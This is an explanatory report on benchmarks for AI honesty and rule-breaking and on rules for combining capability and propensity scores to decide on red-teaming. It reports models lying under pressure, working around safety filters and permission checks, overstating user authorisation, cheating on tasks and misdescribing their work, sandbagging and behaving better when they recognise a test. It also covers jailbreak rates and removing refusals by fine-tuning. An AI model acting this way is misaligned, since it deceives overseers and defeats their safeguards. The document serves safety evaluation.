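Like PropensityBench, MASK measures a model's tendencies under pressure, in this case its honesty. It first asks the model a factual question in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. It then puts the model in a situation that encourages a false answer, such as working for a company that wants a product defect denied. The model fails if it contradicts its earlier answer, but not if it is simply mistaken, which separates lying from ignorance.

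Anthropic includes MASK in its tests of Mythos 5.1. Overall, the company found that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged that doing so would cause little harm.

SOSBench measures how often a model gives harmful answers to hazardous requests in scientific fields such as chemistry and biology. The bad intent comes from the person making the request, so the benchmark mainly tests refusal training, which is a safeguard. If testers send the requests through a finished product, they also test the product's filters.

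StrongREJECT tests how well that safeguard holds up when users attack it. Testers disguise forbidden requests with jailbreaks, and a grader checks whether the model refused. If it answered, the grader also rates how specific and convincing the answer was. Scores range from zero for a refusal to close to one for a detailed, usable answer. Without the quality ratings, the benchmark would overstate the danger of some jailbreaks, which get the model to answer but only with vague or useless text.

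| Instrument | What the model faces | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench | A job it can finish only by breaking a rule | Tendency to break rules under pressure |
| MASK | A reason to say something it believes is false | Tendency to lie |
| SOSBench | Openly harmful scientific requests | A safeguard: refusal |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks | A safeguard: refusal under attack, and the usefulness of what gets through |

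A model can refuse every request to write malware and still take a forbidden shortcut when it gets stuck on a task. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. But in rare cases during internal use, Anthropic caught it working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

In an escalation rule, SOSBench and StrongREJECT results count as evidence about safeguards. A good refusal score doesn't justify skipping deeper testing of a capable model, because determined users can often get past refusals. A developer worried about the model's own misconduct needs results from tests like PropensityBench and MASK.

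### Automated behavioural audits

A benchmark of fixed scenarios covers only the situations its designers wrote down. In an automated behavioural audit, an auditing model receives a short description of a situation, plays the user and often simulates the environment, and changes its approach as the tested model responds. Another model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse.

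An audit adapts, so it is a form of automated red-teaming, but developers also use it as a benchmark. They run the same list of situations on each new model and compare the scores. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* already included such audits, with a filter for unrealistic scenarios. The company's 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios and gave the model real computer tools in a closed environment, according to *Section 4a*, part of a third-party summary of the results.

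Audits can rank models quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far, based on its audit scores. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

The overall score can hide changes that matter to a red team. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim that it had finished a task. If a developer planned to use the model to manage servers, its greater readiness to accept such claims could justify red-teaming regardless of the overall score.

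Comparisons between models are also valid only if the audit stays the same. Adding real computer tools made the audit more realistic, but it also put new models in situations their predecessors had not faced. A better auditing model has a similar effect, because it may draw out bad behaviour that an earlier auditor would have missed.

### Rare behaviour

If a developer runs 300 independent trials and the model never does anything harmful, the result is still consistent with a harmful act in about 1 trial in 100.

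If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful act in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

If a model never misbehaves in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its misbehavior rate is approximately 3/n when that bound is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 trials, the bound is 1%. A model that misbehaves on average once in every 100 trials would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without misbehaving.

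If a model passed all 979 PropensityBench scenarios, each run once, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. After a clean audit of 2,300 sessions, the rate could still be as high as 0.13%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 clean trials.

These limits assume that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model nearly always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they have learned about only 30 situations from 300 runs. The limit is then closer to 10% than 1%. Adding scenarios would help much more than adding repetitions.

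The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1's workarounds, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. This rate can't be compared directly with a benchmark score, because most of those responses probably gave the model no reason to break a rule. If only one response in 1,000 involved a blocked task, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the responses involving blocked tasks. Monitoring can also miss cases.

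Testers use pressure tests partly to get around this problem. These tests put the model in situations where misconduct is more likely, so testers can observe misconduct in hundreds of runs instead of tens of thousands. However, the results don't directly estimate how often misconduct would happen in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, which usually means recognising a test, makes that assumption doubtful. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that some models can use it to look less dangerous, by sandbagging on capability tests or by behaving more cooperatively than usual. Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models will probably be better at concealing deception.

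Such recognition was already common in early 2026. *Overview*, from the same third-party summary as *Section 4a*, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. In December, the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post on its pre-release testing. The institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

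Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it, by examining their internal activity during audits. An investigator looks for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how clearly those signs connect to something the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness shaped a concrete choice. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

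cheema objects that the company did not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. That is the information an evaluator most needs. A model might notice a test and add a remark about it, or it might notice a test and decide not to cheat. Both could count towards the 43%, but only the second makes a propensity score misleading.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. It used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and compared the ordinary prompt with one that began with a sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

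| Model | Cheating rate, ordinary prompt | Cheating rate, told it is a behaviour benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, but it cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the chart covers one environment and one added sentence. In June, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness was much higher in Sonnet 5 but had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The Fable result, though tentative, suggests that a developer cannot assume these effects will stay modest in its next model.

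The finding also makes an apparently good result harder to interpret. On an unfinished benchmark of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The difference could mean that Fable 5.2 cheats less, or that it more often recognises the tasks as tests. In some of the runs marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had misdescribed what its own solutions did, so at first the grader seemed to be mistaken and the score too high.

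Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Mowshowitz explains, so it is worth seeing what the figures would imply together. Suppose the model believes it is in a test in 96% of benchmark runs and cheats in 7% of those, but cheats in 34% of the rest. The benchmark would show:

(0.96 × 7%) + (0.04 × 34%) ≈ 8%

If the model then met the same kind of task in real use and did not suspect a test, it would cheat 34% of the time, more than four times as often as the benchmark score suggests. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tests and considering that a task might be a test is weaker than believing it is one. The model may also have had suspicions under the ordinary prompt, in which case it could cheat more than 34% of the time when it suspects nothing.

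Evaluation awareness also weakens the bound given by the rule of three. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 300 clean trials, only 12 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. With only 12 clean trials, the true rate of bad behavior in that condition could plausibly be more than 20%.

A high score for bad behaviour is more informative than a low one when the model appears to think the situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a model that often justified attacks on real people by reasoning, without good grounds, that the targets were part of a simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to hold this belief. A model that invents such an excuse in a test could do the same in real use.

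Evaluators can try to measure how much a low score depends on the model's awareness of being tested. They can repeat part of the benchmark with and without a sentence identifying it as a test, as peralice did, and compare the scores. They can also base scenarios on records of real work, which makes the test harder to distinguish from ordinary use. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic went further and suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. None of these methods guarantees that the model no longer suspects a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more widespread than the company believes.

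If the score barely changes across these checks, a low score is reasonable evidence that the model behaves well in the conditions tested. If the score changes a lot, or the developer has not run the checks, a low score shows only how the model behaves when it may detect that it is being observed. The developer should then treat the model's propensity as unknown and not use the score as a reason to skip red-team testing.

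## Rules for combining the two scores

A developer with a capability score and a propensity score for the same model still needs a rule for using both to decide whether the model needs deeper red-teaming. The obvious rules differ most on models that are very capable but appear well behaved.

The propensity benchmark must also provide information that the capability benchmark doesn't. If propensity scores rose in step with capability scores, the developer could predict one from the other and would gain almost nothing by running both tests.

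### Whether the propensity score adds information

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known check of this kind but now mostly of historical interest, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. It used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A model's capabilities score was its result on the single weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation.

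They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, always counting a higher safety score as safer, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
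|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, in three fields | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

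The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong, and more capable models do this better. It is easy to mistake for a propensity benchmark. If a developer used it as the propensity score, its most capable models would nearly always look the safest, and the developer would have little reason to give any of them deeper red-team testing.

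The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse on safety. Ren and colleagues counted this in a benchmark's favour, because a company can't improve its score just by building a bigger model. For an escalation rule, though, a strong correlation in either direction makes a benchmark redundant. WMDP, for example, is a capability test with its scores inverted. Squaring the correlations gives a rough measure of overlap. The sycophancy ranking shares about 45% of its variation with the capability ranking, MACHIAVELLI about 25%, and the jailbreak tests between 8% and 18%.

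The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are long out of date, and developers have since changed how they train models, but the method is still useful. Ren and colleagues warn against guessing a benchmark's correlation from its subject, so a developer should calculate it for its own models and tests.

Sehwag and colleagues made a similar comparison for PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent will use a forbidden tool that works when the permitted one keeps failing. They compared their 12 models' scores under full pressure with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that general capability was "largely decoupled" from propensity.

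The paper is inconsistent about whether more capable models behave better or worse. According to the chart's caption, capability has a weak positive correlation with the PropensityScore, so more capable models behave slightly worse. According to the main text, capability has a weak positive correlation with safety, defined as 100 minus the PropensityScore, so they behave slightly better. One of the two must be wrong, because subtracting a score from 100 reverses the sign of its correlation.

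Twelve models are too few to establish the direction of the correlation. The 95% interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship either way. To estimate the correlation to within about 0.2, the team would have needed roughly 100 models, and probably more, because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

Comparisons between individual models better justify the second score, because they show gaps in behavior that general ability would not have predicted. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were both among the strongest models of mid-2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool more than seven times as often. Among weaker models, Qwen 2.5 32B used it in 22.9% of scenarios and Llama 3.1 70B in 55.4%.

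LMArena ratings also measure how much people like a model's answers. An escalation rule for cyberattacks should be based on the correlation between hacking ability and misconduct in cybersecurity tasks, which could be quite different from the correlation with LMArena ratings. A propensity score must also help predict what red teams find. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that the benchmark is useful, since random numbers would be uncorrelated with capability too.

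### Four rules applied to four models

Suppose a developer scores four models from 0 to 100 on capability and propensity, where a higher propensity score means worse behaviour. The developer treats capability as high at 70 or above and propensity as high at 30 or above. These numbers are invented.

Under an AND rule, the developer sends a model to the red team only if both scores are high. Under an OR rule, one high score is enough. An index combines the scores into a single number, here capability times propensity divided by 100, with a cut-off of 20. Under a capability-first rule, the developer uses the capability score alone to decide whether to send the model to the red team, and the propensity score to decide what the red team looks for.

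| Model | Capability | Propensity | AND | OR | Product | Capability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | No | Yes | 9, no | Yes: misuse |
| B | 85 | 60 | Yes | Yes | 51, yes | Yes: misuse and the model's own misconduct |
| C | 30 | 80 | No | Yes | 24, yes | No |
| D | 40 | 20 | No | No | 8, no | No |

All four rules escalate B, and none escalates D. They disagree about A, which is highly capable and rarely misbehaves, and C, which often misbehaves but can't do much. The product rule gives the strangest result, because it flags C but not A, the most capable of the four. Under that rule, a model with a perfect capability score would not get deeper red-teaming if its propensity score were below 20.

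Multiplying the two scores would give the chance that a model does something harmful if the propensity score were the chance that it tries and the capability score were the chance that it succeeds when it tries. But benchmark scores are not those probabilities. A model that gets 58% on a virology test does not have a 58% chance of helping someone make a virus, and a model's propensity score from a high-pressure test is not the rate at which it misbehaves in ordinary work.

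The product also depends on where each scale starts. If the capability benchmark is a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random will score about 25. Rescaling the test so that random guessing scores zero cuts C's capability from 30 to about 7 and its product from 24 to about 5. A's product falls only from 9 to 8.7, so A now ranks above C.

In a weighted average, one low score doesn't cancel the other, but the developer has to choose the weights. With equal weights, A averages 50 and C averages 55. A overtakes C only when capability gets more than about 54% of the weight. In choosing the weights, the developer decides whether a capable, well-behaved model is more worrying than a weak, badly behaved one, and it is better to make that decision openly than to leave it implicit in a formula.

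### The case for requiring both

A model can do harm only if it has the means and something leads it to use them. If C tries to break into a server and fails, nobody loses any data. If A can break in but never does so without permission, its ability harms no one. B has both the ability and a habit of breaking rules, so a developer with time for only one red-team evaluation should probably test B.

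Red-team time limits which rule a developer can use. Suppose a developer makes 40 model versions a year, of which 20 have high capability and 12 have high propensity. If the scores are unrelated, the AND rule sends about 6 versions to the red team, the capability-first rule sends 20, and the OR rule sends about 26. One team that spends three weeks on each version can test about 17 a year.

The correlation between the scores affects these numbers. If all 12 versions with high propensity also had high capability, the AND rule would escalate 12 versions and the OR rule 20. The choice of rule matters less when the two benchmarks flag more of the same versions.

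### Requiring both fails for misuse

A person determined to misuse a model can get around its low propensity without reducing its capability. The AND rule therefore misses the main danger from A.

The easiest way to get past a model's refusals is to keep trying. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time within 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, well below the cut-off of 30 in the example. A benchmark that tried each harmful request only once would therefore make the model look safer than it is.

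Recent models still have this problem, though some resist jailbreaks much better. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, that chance was 6.2% on requests for help with biological weapons. Assuming again that attempts are independent, an attacker would have about a 47% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did better on chemical weapons, at 1.4%, but an attacker would still have about even odds within 50 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a company may close the account of someone who keeps asking.

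An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can fine-tune it instead of asking repeatedly. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a fairly small set of examples, can remove refusals while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, but an attacker would first have to steal the weights of a closed one. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists theft of weights as one of three risks that companies prepare for in their safety frameworks, alongside misuse through the company's own service and misaligned behaviour by the model. A company that prepares for theft can't assume that a stolen model will keep refusing harmful requests.

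Another reason to examine A is that open-weight models may soon match its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that they were less than a year behind the leading closed models. If a red team finds that A could give a novice serious help with a weapon, a model with similar abilities and removable refusals may be available to everyone within a year. Governments and laboratories could use that warning even if A itself never helped anyone.

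Refusals and filters do stop many people, since a casual user may give up after two refusals and a hosted service can detect repeated attempts. This is a good reason to have safeguards, but it doesn't justify using the AND rule to skip red-teaming when a model has a good refusal score. Part of the red team's job is to find out whether the safeguards withstand a determined attacker, and a developer that skipped the test would be assuming that they do.

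Multiplying the scores has the same flaw as the AND rule, since a low propensity score cancels a high capability score. The OR rule escalates A but also C, so specialists would spend weeks on a model that readily helps with an attack but isn't capable enough to be of much use. For misuse, the capability-first rule makes the best use of their time. It escalates A and B, and testers can still use the propensity score for planning. If a model already complies with most harmful requests, they can concentrate on how useful its answers are. If it usually refuses, they need to allow time for jailbreaks or ask for a version without refusal training.

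### The model's own misconduct is harder

Requiring both scores to be high before deeper testing is more reasonable when the concern is the model's own misconduct, because no attacker is trying to get around a low propensity. In that case, passing A under the AND rule could be correct.

But it depends on the propensity score being right. The experiments on evaluation awareness showed that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If A would misbehave in 40% of comparable situations outside a test, the AND rule should have flagged it but didn't. A developer that uses the rule should treat an untrustworthy propensity score as high, so a capable model goes to the red team unless the developer has good evidence that it behaves well.

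The capability half of the rule is becoming less useful for the strongest models. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes "inability arguments", in which a developer argues that a model lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe. METR relied mainly on such an argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes, far short of what it would need to run AI research by itself or spread copies of itself. METR's later tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed that such arguments get harder to sustain as models improve.

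Once every new frontier model passes the capability cut-off, an AND rule depends only on the propensity score, which is the score that evaluation awareness is most likely to distort. An OR rule then escalates every new frontier model, so it no longer helps the developer choose among them.

The product comes closest to measuring a real quantity here, the chance of a break-in, but a cut-off of 20 could be far too high. If A's scores are read as literal probabilities, it has a 10% chance of attempting a break-in when it gets stuck and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries, so it would break in 9 times in every 100 such situations. If customers' agents got stuck 1,000 times a day, A would cause 90 break-ins a day and still pass. The cut-off should depend on how often the model will face the situation and how bad the result would be.

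C deserves more attention here than it did for misuse. Sehwag and colleagues point out that a model can gain capabilities quickly through fine-tuning or new tools. If a company connects C to good hacking tools, its capability may jump while its readiness to break rules stays the same. Some harm also takes very little skill. An agent with an administrator's password can delete a customer database without knowing how to hack, so a low score on a hacking benchmark is little assurance against that kind of harm.

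A capability-first rule would miss C. It would also miss a fifth model, E, which scores 60 on both measures. E is closer to being dangerous than C and breaks rules as often as B. One remedy is to lower the capability cut-off for badly behaved models, for example to 50 when propensity is 30 or more. E would then go to the red team. C would still fall below the cut-off, but its developer could run a cheap automated audit, try to correct the behaviour with more training, and test it again before giving it new tools or permissions.

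The same rule also needs an exception for A. In the table, the red team tests A only for misuse because its propensity score is low. If the developer hasn't checked whether that score depends on A recognising the test, the team should also look for misconduct. With those two changes, capability first is the most defensible of the four rules. A good propensity score can narrow the red team's work but never cancel it, and a bad score can send a less capable model to the red team.

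### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has run an index of this type since 2025. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from leading developers worldwide on cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. In each field, a model gets a Capability Score, a Safety Score and a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety.

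The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 developers. Over the preceding year, the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risk, 17% in chemical risk and 50% in loss of control. Each record reflects only the riskiest model so far in that field, so it cannot fall even if the average model becomes safer.

An index can rise because models become more capable, because they become less safe, or both. In cyber offence, the report's separate results suggest that the cause is greater capability. The top score on CyBench rose from 25 to 40 in a year, and the top score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. The report also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Someone who saw only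 the index would not know whether to work on the models' abilities or their behaviour.

Most of the behaviour tests the report describes, including SOSBench and StrongREJECT, measure safeguards. The honesty test MASK is closer to a test of propensity, and the report treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control. For misuse, then, the index largely combines what a model can do with how well it refuses, and a jailbreak or fine-tuning can undo those refusals.

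The GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four fields, although they included some of the most capable models of the time. They were also the only families whose models always scored above 80 on StrongREJECT. An index meant to tell the public which products are risky to have in circulation should treat model A the same way. But a developer that used the same index to assign red teams could overlook its most capable models because their refusals worked well on a benchmark.

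Concordia AI also identifies a Risk Pareto Frontier, which keeps the two scores separate. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. If safety is 100 minus propensity, A is on the frontier because no model is more capable, and C is on it because no model is less safe. B is on it because the only more capable model, A, is safer. D is not on it because B is both more capable and less safe. Most of the models on the frontier in the first report were reasoning models.

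In this example, the frontier gives the same result as the OR rule and doesn't require weights or cut-offs. But it only compares models with one another, so some model will always be on it, even if every model is harmless. A dangerous model can also be left off because another model scores slightly higher. For example, B would keep a new model with a capability of 84 and a propensity of 59 off the frontier, even though the two are almost identical. A developer can use the frontier to decide which model to test first, but still needs fixed cut-offs to decide whether a model needs testing at all.

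In May 2026, Concordia AI announced a first-quarter report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, under the headline finding that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Averaging the platform's four fields into one number could have hidden the stagnation. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July and reported on 12 August that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

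A severalfold rise is much larger than the 17% to 50% in the first report, but the figures may not be comparable because the new version came between them. A small gain in capability can also produce a very large change in an index that jumps whenever a model crosses a threshold. Before reacting to such a jump, a developer should check the underlying scores and rerun an older model under the new method.

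Gray Swan avoids some of these difficulties by publishing its scores separately. Its page for Gemini 4 Neon lists a 5.7% chance of a successful jailbreak for chemical weapons, a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and an 8.0% rate of "reward hacking" (cheating to complete an ordinary task). A developer could use the first two figures to plan tests for misuse and the third to plan tests for the model's own misconduct, but an average of the three would not help with either.

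### Shanghai AI Laboratory's separate treatment of propensity

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with Concordia AI, gives propensity a different role in each kind of risk. It sorts risks by their "threat source", which is a malicious person outside the company in cases of misuse and the model's own propensity to undermine human control in cases of loss of control.

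The laboratory then considers how the threat source could combine with an enabling capability and a deployment environment to cause harm. Harm requires all three, so this is an AND rule with a third condition. In misuse, the threat source is a person, so it remains even if the model is well behaved. The framework can therefore treat A as a misuse risk, which the AND rule in the example could not. For loss of control, A's low propensity would count in its favour if the laboratory trusted the measurement.

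The laboratory measures capability in cyber offence with capture-the-flag challenges and autonomous attacks. For scheming, it measures propensity by testing whether models lie under pressure or underperform on purpose. For self-replication, it tests capability and propensity separately, because a model that can copy itself but doesn't try calls for different precautions from one that tries and fails.

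The framework sorts the results into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, and one in the red zone cannot be released until its developer has reduced the risk. Because the zones determine safeguards and release, they serve as capability thresholds. A developer would still need a lower escalation threshold to decide when a green-zone model should go to a red team.

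A change in propensity can also move a model between zones faster than a change in capability would. In the laboratory's tests, contaminating as little as 1% to 5% of the data made models dishonest in unrelated subjects. A small error in a fine-tuning dataset could therefore make model A much more like model B in an afternoon, without changing its capability score. The developer should rerun the propensity benchmark after every round of training.

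## Setting the escalation threshold from benchmark and red-team results

The four-model example used invented cut-offs of 70 for capability and 30 for propensity. To set real ones, a developer can look at models that went through both kinds of test and see which benchmark scores went with serious red-team findings. This process, known as calibration, has four steps:

1. Choose models that cover the whole range of scores, and put every one through both the benchmarks and the red team.
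2. Plot each model's score against the red team's verdict.
3. Estimate the chance of a serious finding at each score.
4. Decide how high that chance must be to justify red-teaming, and read off the matching score.

The developer has to define in advance what counts as a serious finding. For a hacking benchmark, a serious finding might be that the red team got the model to break into a well-defended server without human help. The red team shouldn't see the benchmark scores, because testers who know that a model scored high may search harder and find more.

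### From paired results to a curve

Suppose a developer has put 40 model versions through a hacking benchmark and a full red-team evaluation, with these illustrative results:

| Benchmark score | Versions | Serious findings | Share with a finding | Chance on the fitted curve, mid-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 20–39 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 40–59 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 27% |
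| 60–79 | 7 | 5 | 71% | 73% |
| 80–100 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 95% |

The shares are rough because each comes from only a few versions. A single finding in the top row would raise its share from 0% to 12.5%. Logistic regression smooths out such jumps by fitting an S-shaped curve to all 40 results.

The method works with odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Logistic regression assumes that each extra point on the benchmark multiplies the odds of a finding by the same factor, and it picks the curve that makes the observed results most likely. For the results above, the curve is approximately:

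chance of a serious finding = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>6 − 0.1 × score</sup>)

Each 10-point increase in the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The chance is 2% at a score of 20, 12% at 40 and 50% at 60.

The developer can add a propensity score to the same formula as a second term. The fitted weights then show how much each score contributes to predicting red-team findings, so the developer doesn't have to guess them or choose between an AND rule and an OR rule. Fitting separate curves for misuse and for the model's own misconduct is better, because a low propensity score is much less reassuring for misuse.

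The curve must give accurate probabilities as well as rank the models correctly. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a formula that divides every patient's cancer risk by 10. It would still rank the patients correctly, but it would tell a man with a 40% risk that his risk was 4%, and he might decide against a biopsy. A developer can check for this error by looking at all the model versions to which the curve gave about a 10% chance of a serious finding and seeing whether roughly one in ten had one.

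### Missed hazards and false alarms

Lowering the escalation threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. With a threshold of 60, the developer would have red-teamed 10 of the 40 versions, including 2 false alarms, and missed 4 of the 12 that had serious findings. At 40, it would have red-teamed 22 versions, with 11 false alarms and 1 miss. At 20, it would have red-teamed 32, with 20 false alarms and no misses.

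A second test can change that tradeoff. In another illustrative case, a developer has two tests and 100 model versions, 10 of which are hazardous. Each test flags 80% of the hazardous versions and clears 90% of the harmless ones. One test alone flags 17 versions, 8 hazardous and 9 harmless, and misses 2 hazardous ones.

If the tests' errors are independent, both tests miss the same hazard 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). An OR rule, which flags a version when either test does, therefore misses 0.4 hazards on average but flags about 27 versions. An AND rule, which flags a version only when both tests do, catches a hazard 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so it misses 3.6 hazards on average and flags about 7 versions.

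| Rule | Versions flagged | False alarms | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| OR, independent errors | 26.7 | 17.1 | 0.4 |
| AND, independent errors | 7.3 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| OR, errors correlated at 0.5 | 21.9 | 13.1 | 1.2 |
| AND, errors correlated at 0.5 | 12.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

The last two rows are for tests that tend to be wrong about the same models. At a correlation of 0.5, the OR rule misses three times as many hazards as it would with independent errors. At a correlation of 1, the second test always gives the same result as the first, so both rules are equivalent to using one test.

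*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading it can be to assume independence. It uses records of 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of the 10 cancers, and the second missed the same cancer as the first. An OR rule, which flags a patient if either test is positive, therefore caught 90% of cancers. It would have caught 99% if the errors had been independent. With only 10 cancers, the rule's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

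Capability and propensity benchmarks can share errors too. Evaluation awareness or badly configured tools could make both scores misleadingly low. A developer should therefore estimate the correlation from models tested on both benchmarks, or at least calculate how the rule would perform under several plausible correlations.

### When a red-team evaluation is worth its cost

To choose between these rules, the developer has to compare the cost of a needless evaluation with the cost of a missed hazard. Let:

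- p be the chance that the model is hazardous
- c be the cost of the red-team evaluation
- d be the chance that the evaluation finds the hazard and leads to action
- L be the loss that this action would avoid.

The developer pays c whatever the result. The expected benefit is p × d × L, because the evaluation helps only if the model is hazardous, the red team finds the hazard and the developer acts. Testing is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, so the rule is:

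escalate when p > c ÷ (d × L)

With illustrative values of $0.5 million for c, 0.8 for d and $100 million for L, the cut-off is 0.5 ÷ 80, or about 0.6%. Red-teaming breaks even at this chance of a version being hazardous. Testing 160 such versions would cost $80 million, and on average one would be hazardous. An 80% chance of avoiding a $100 million loss is also worth $80 million.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to test or treat. Vickers and colleagues explain that a doctor who does biopsies only when the chance of dangerous cancer is above 10% considers a missed cancer nine times worse than a needless biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a 0.6% cut-off implies that a missed hazard is about 160 times worse than a needless red-team evaluation.

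People tend to set such cut-offs much higher when they rely on intuition. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors would treat suspected tuberculosis. Most doctors put the cut-off between 20% and 50%, while calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put it at around 2% to 3%. This may be because doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. The formulas may also leave out things that matter to doctors, such as pressure on clinics. An AI developer could make a similar mistake, because a delayed release is easier to notice than a missed hazard. Estimating c, d and L before discussing the cut-off would make the mistake easier to catch.

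The same review helps explain why the escalation threshold should be lower than the capability threshold. In one study of patients with HIV, doctors' choices implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient for tuberculosis without further testing only once the chance of disease reached about 80%. If a good test was available, it was worth using once the chance reached about 8%. Red-teaming is like the test, and stronger safeguards are like the treatment.

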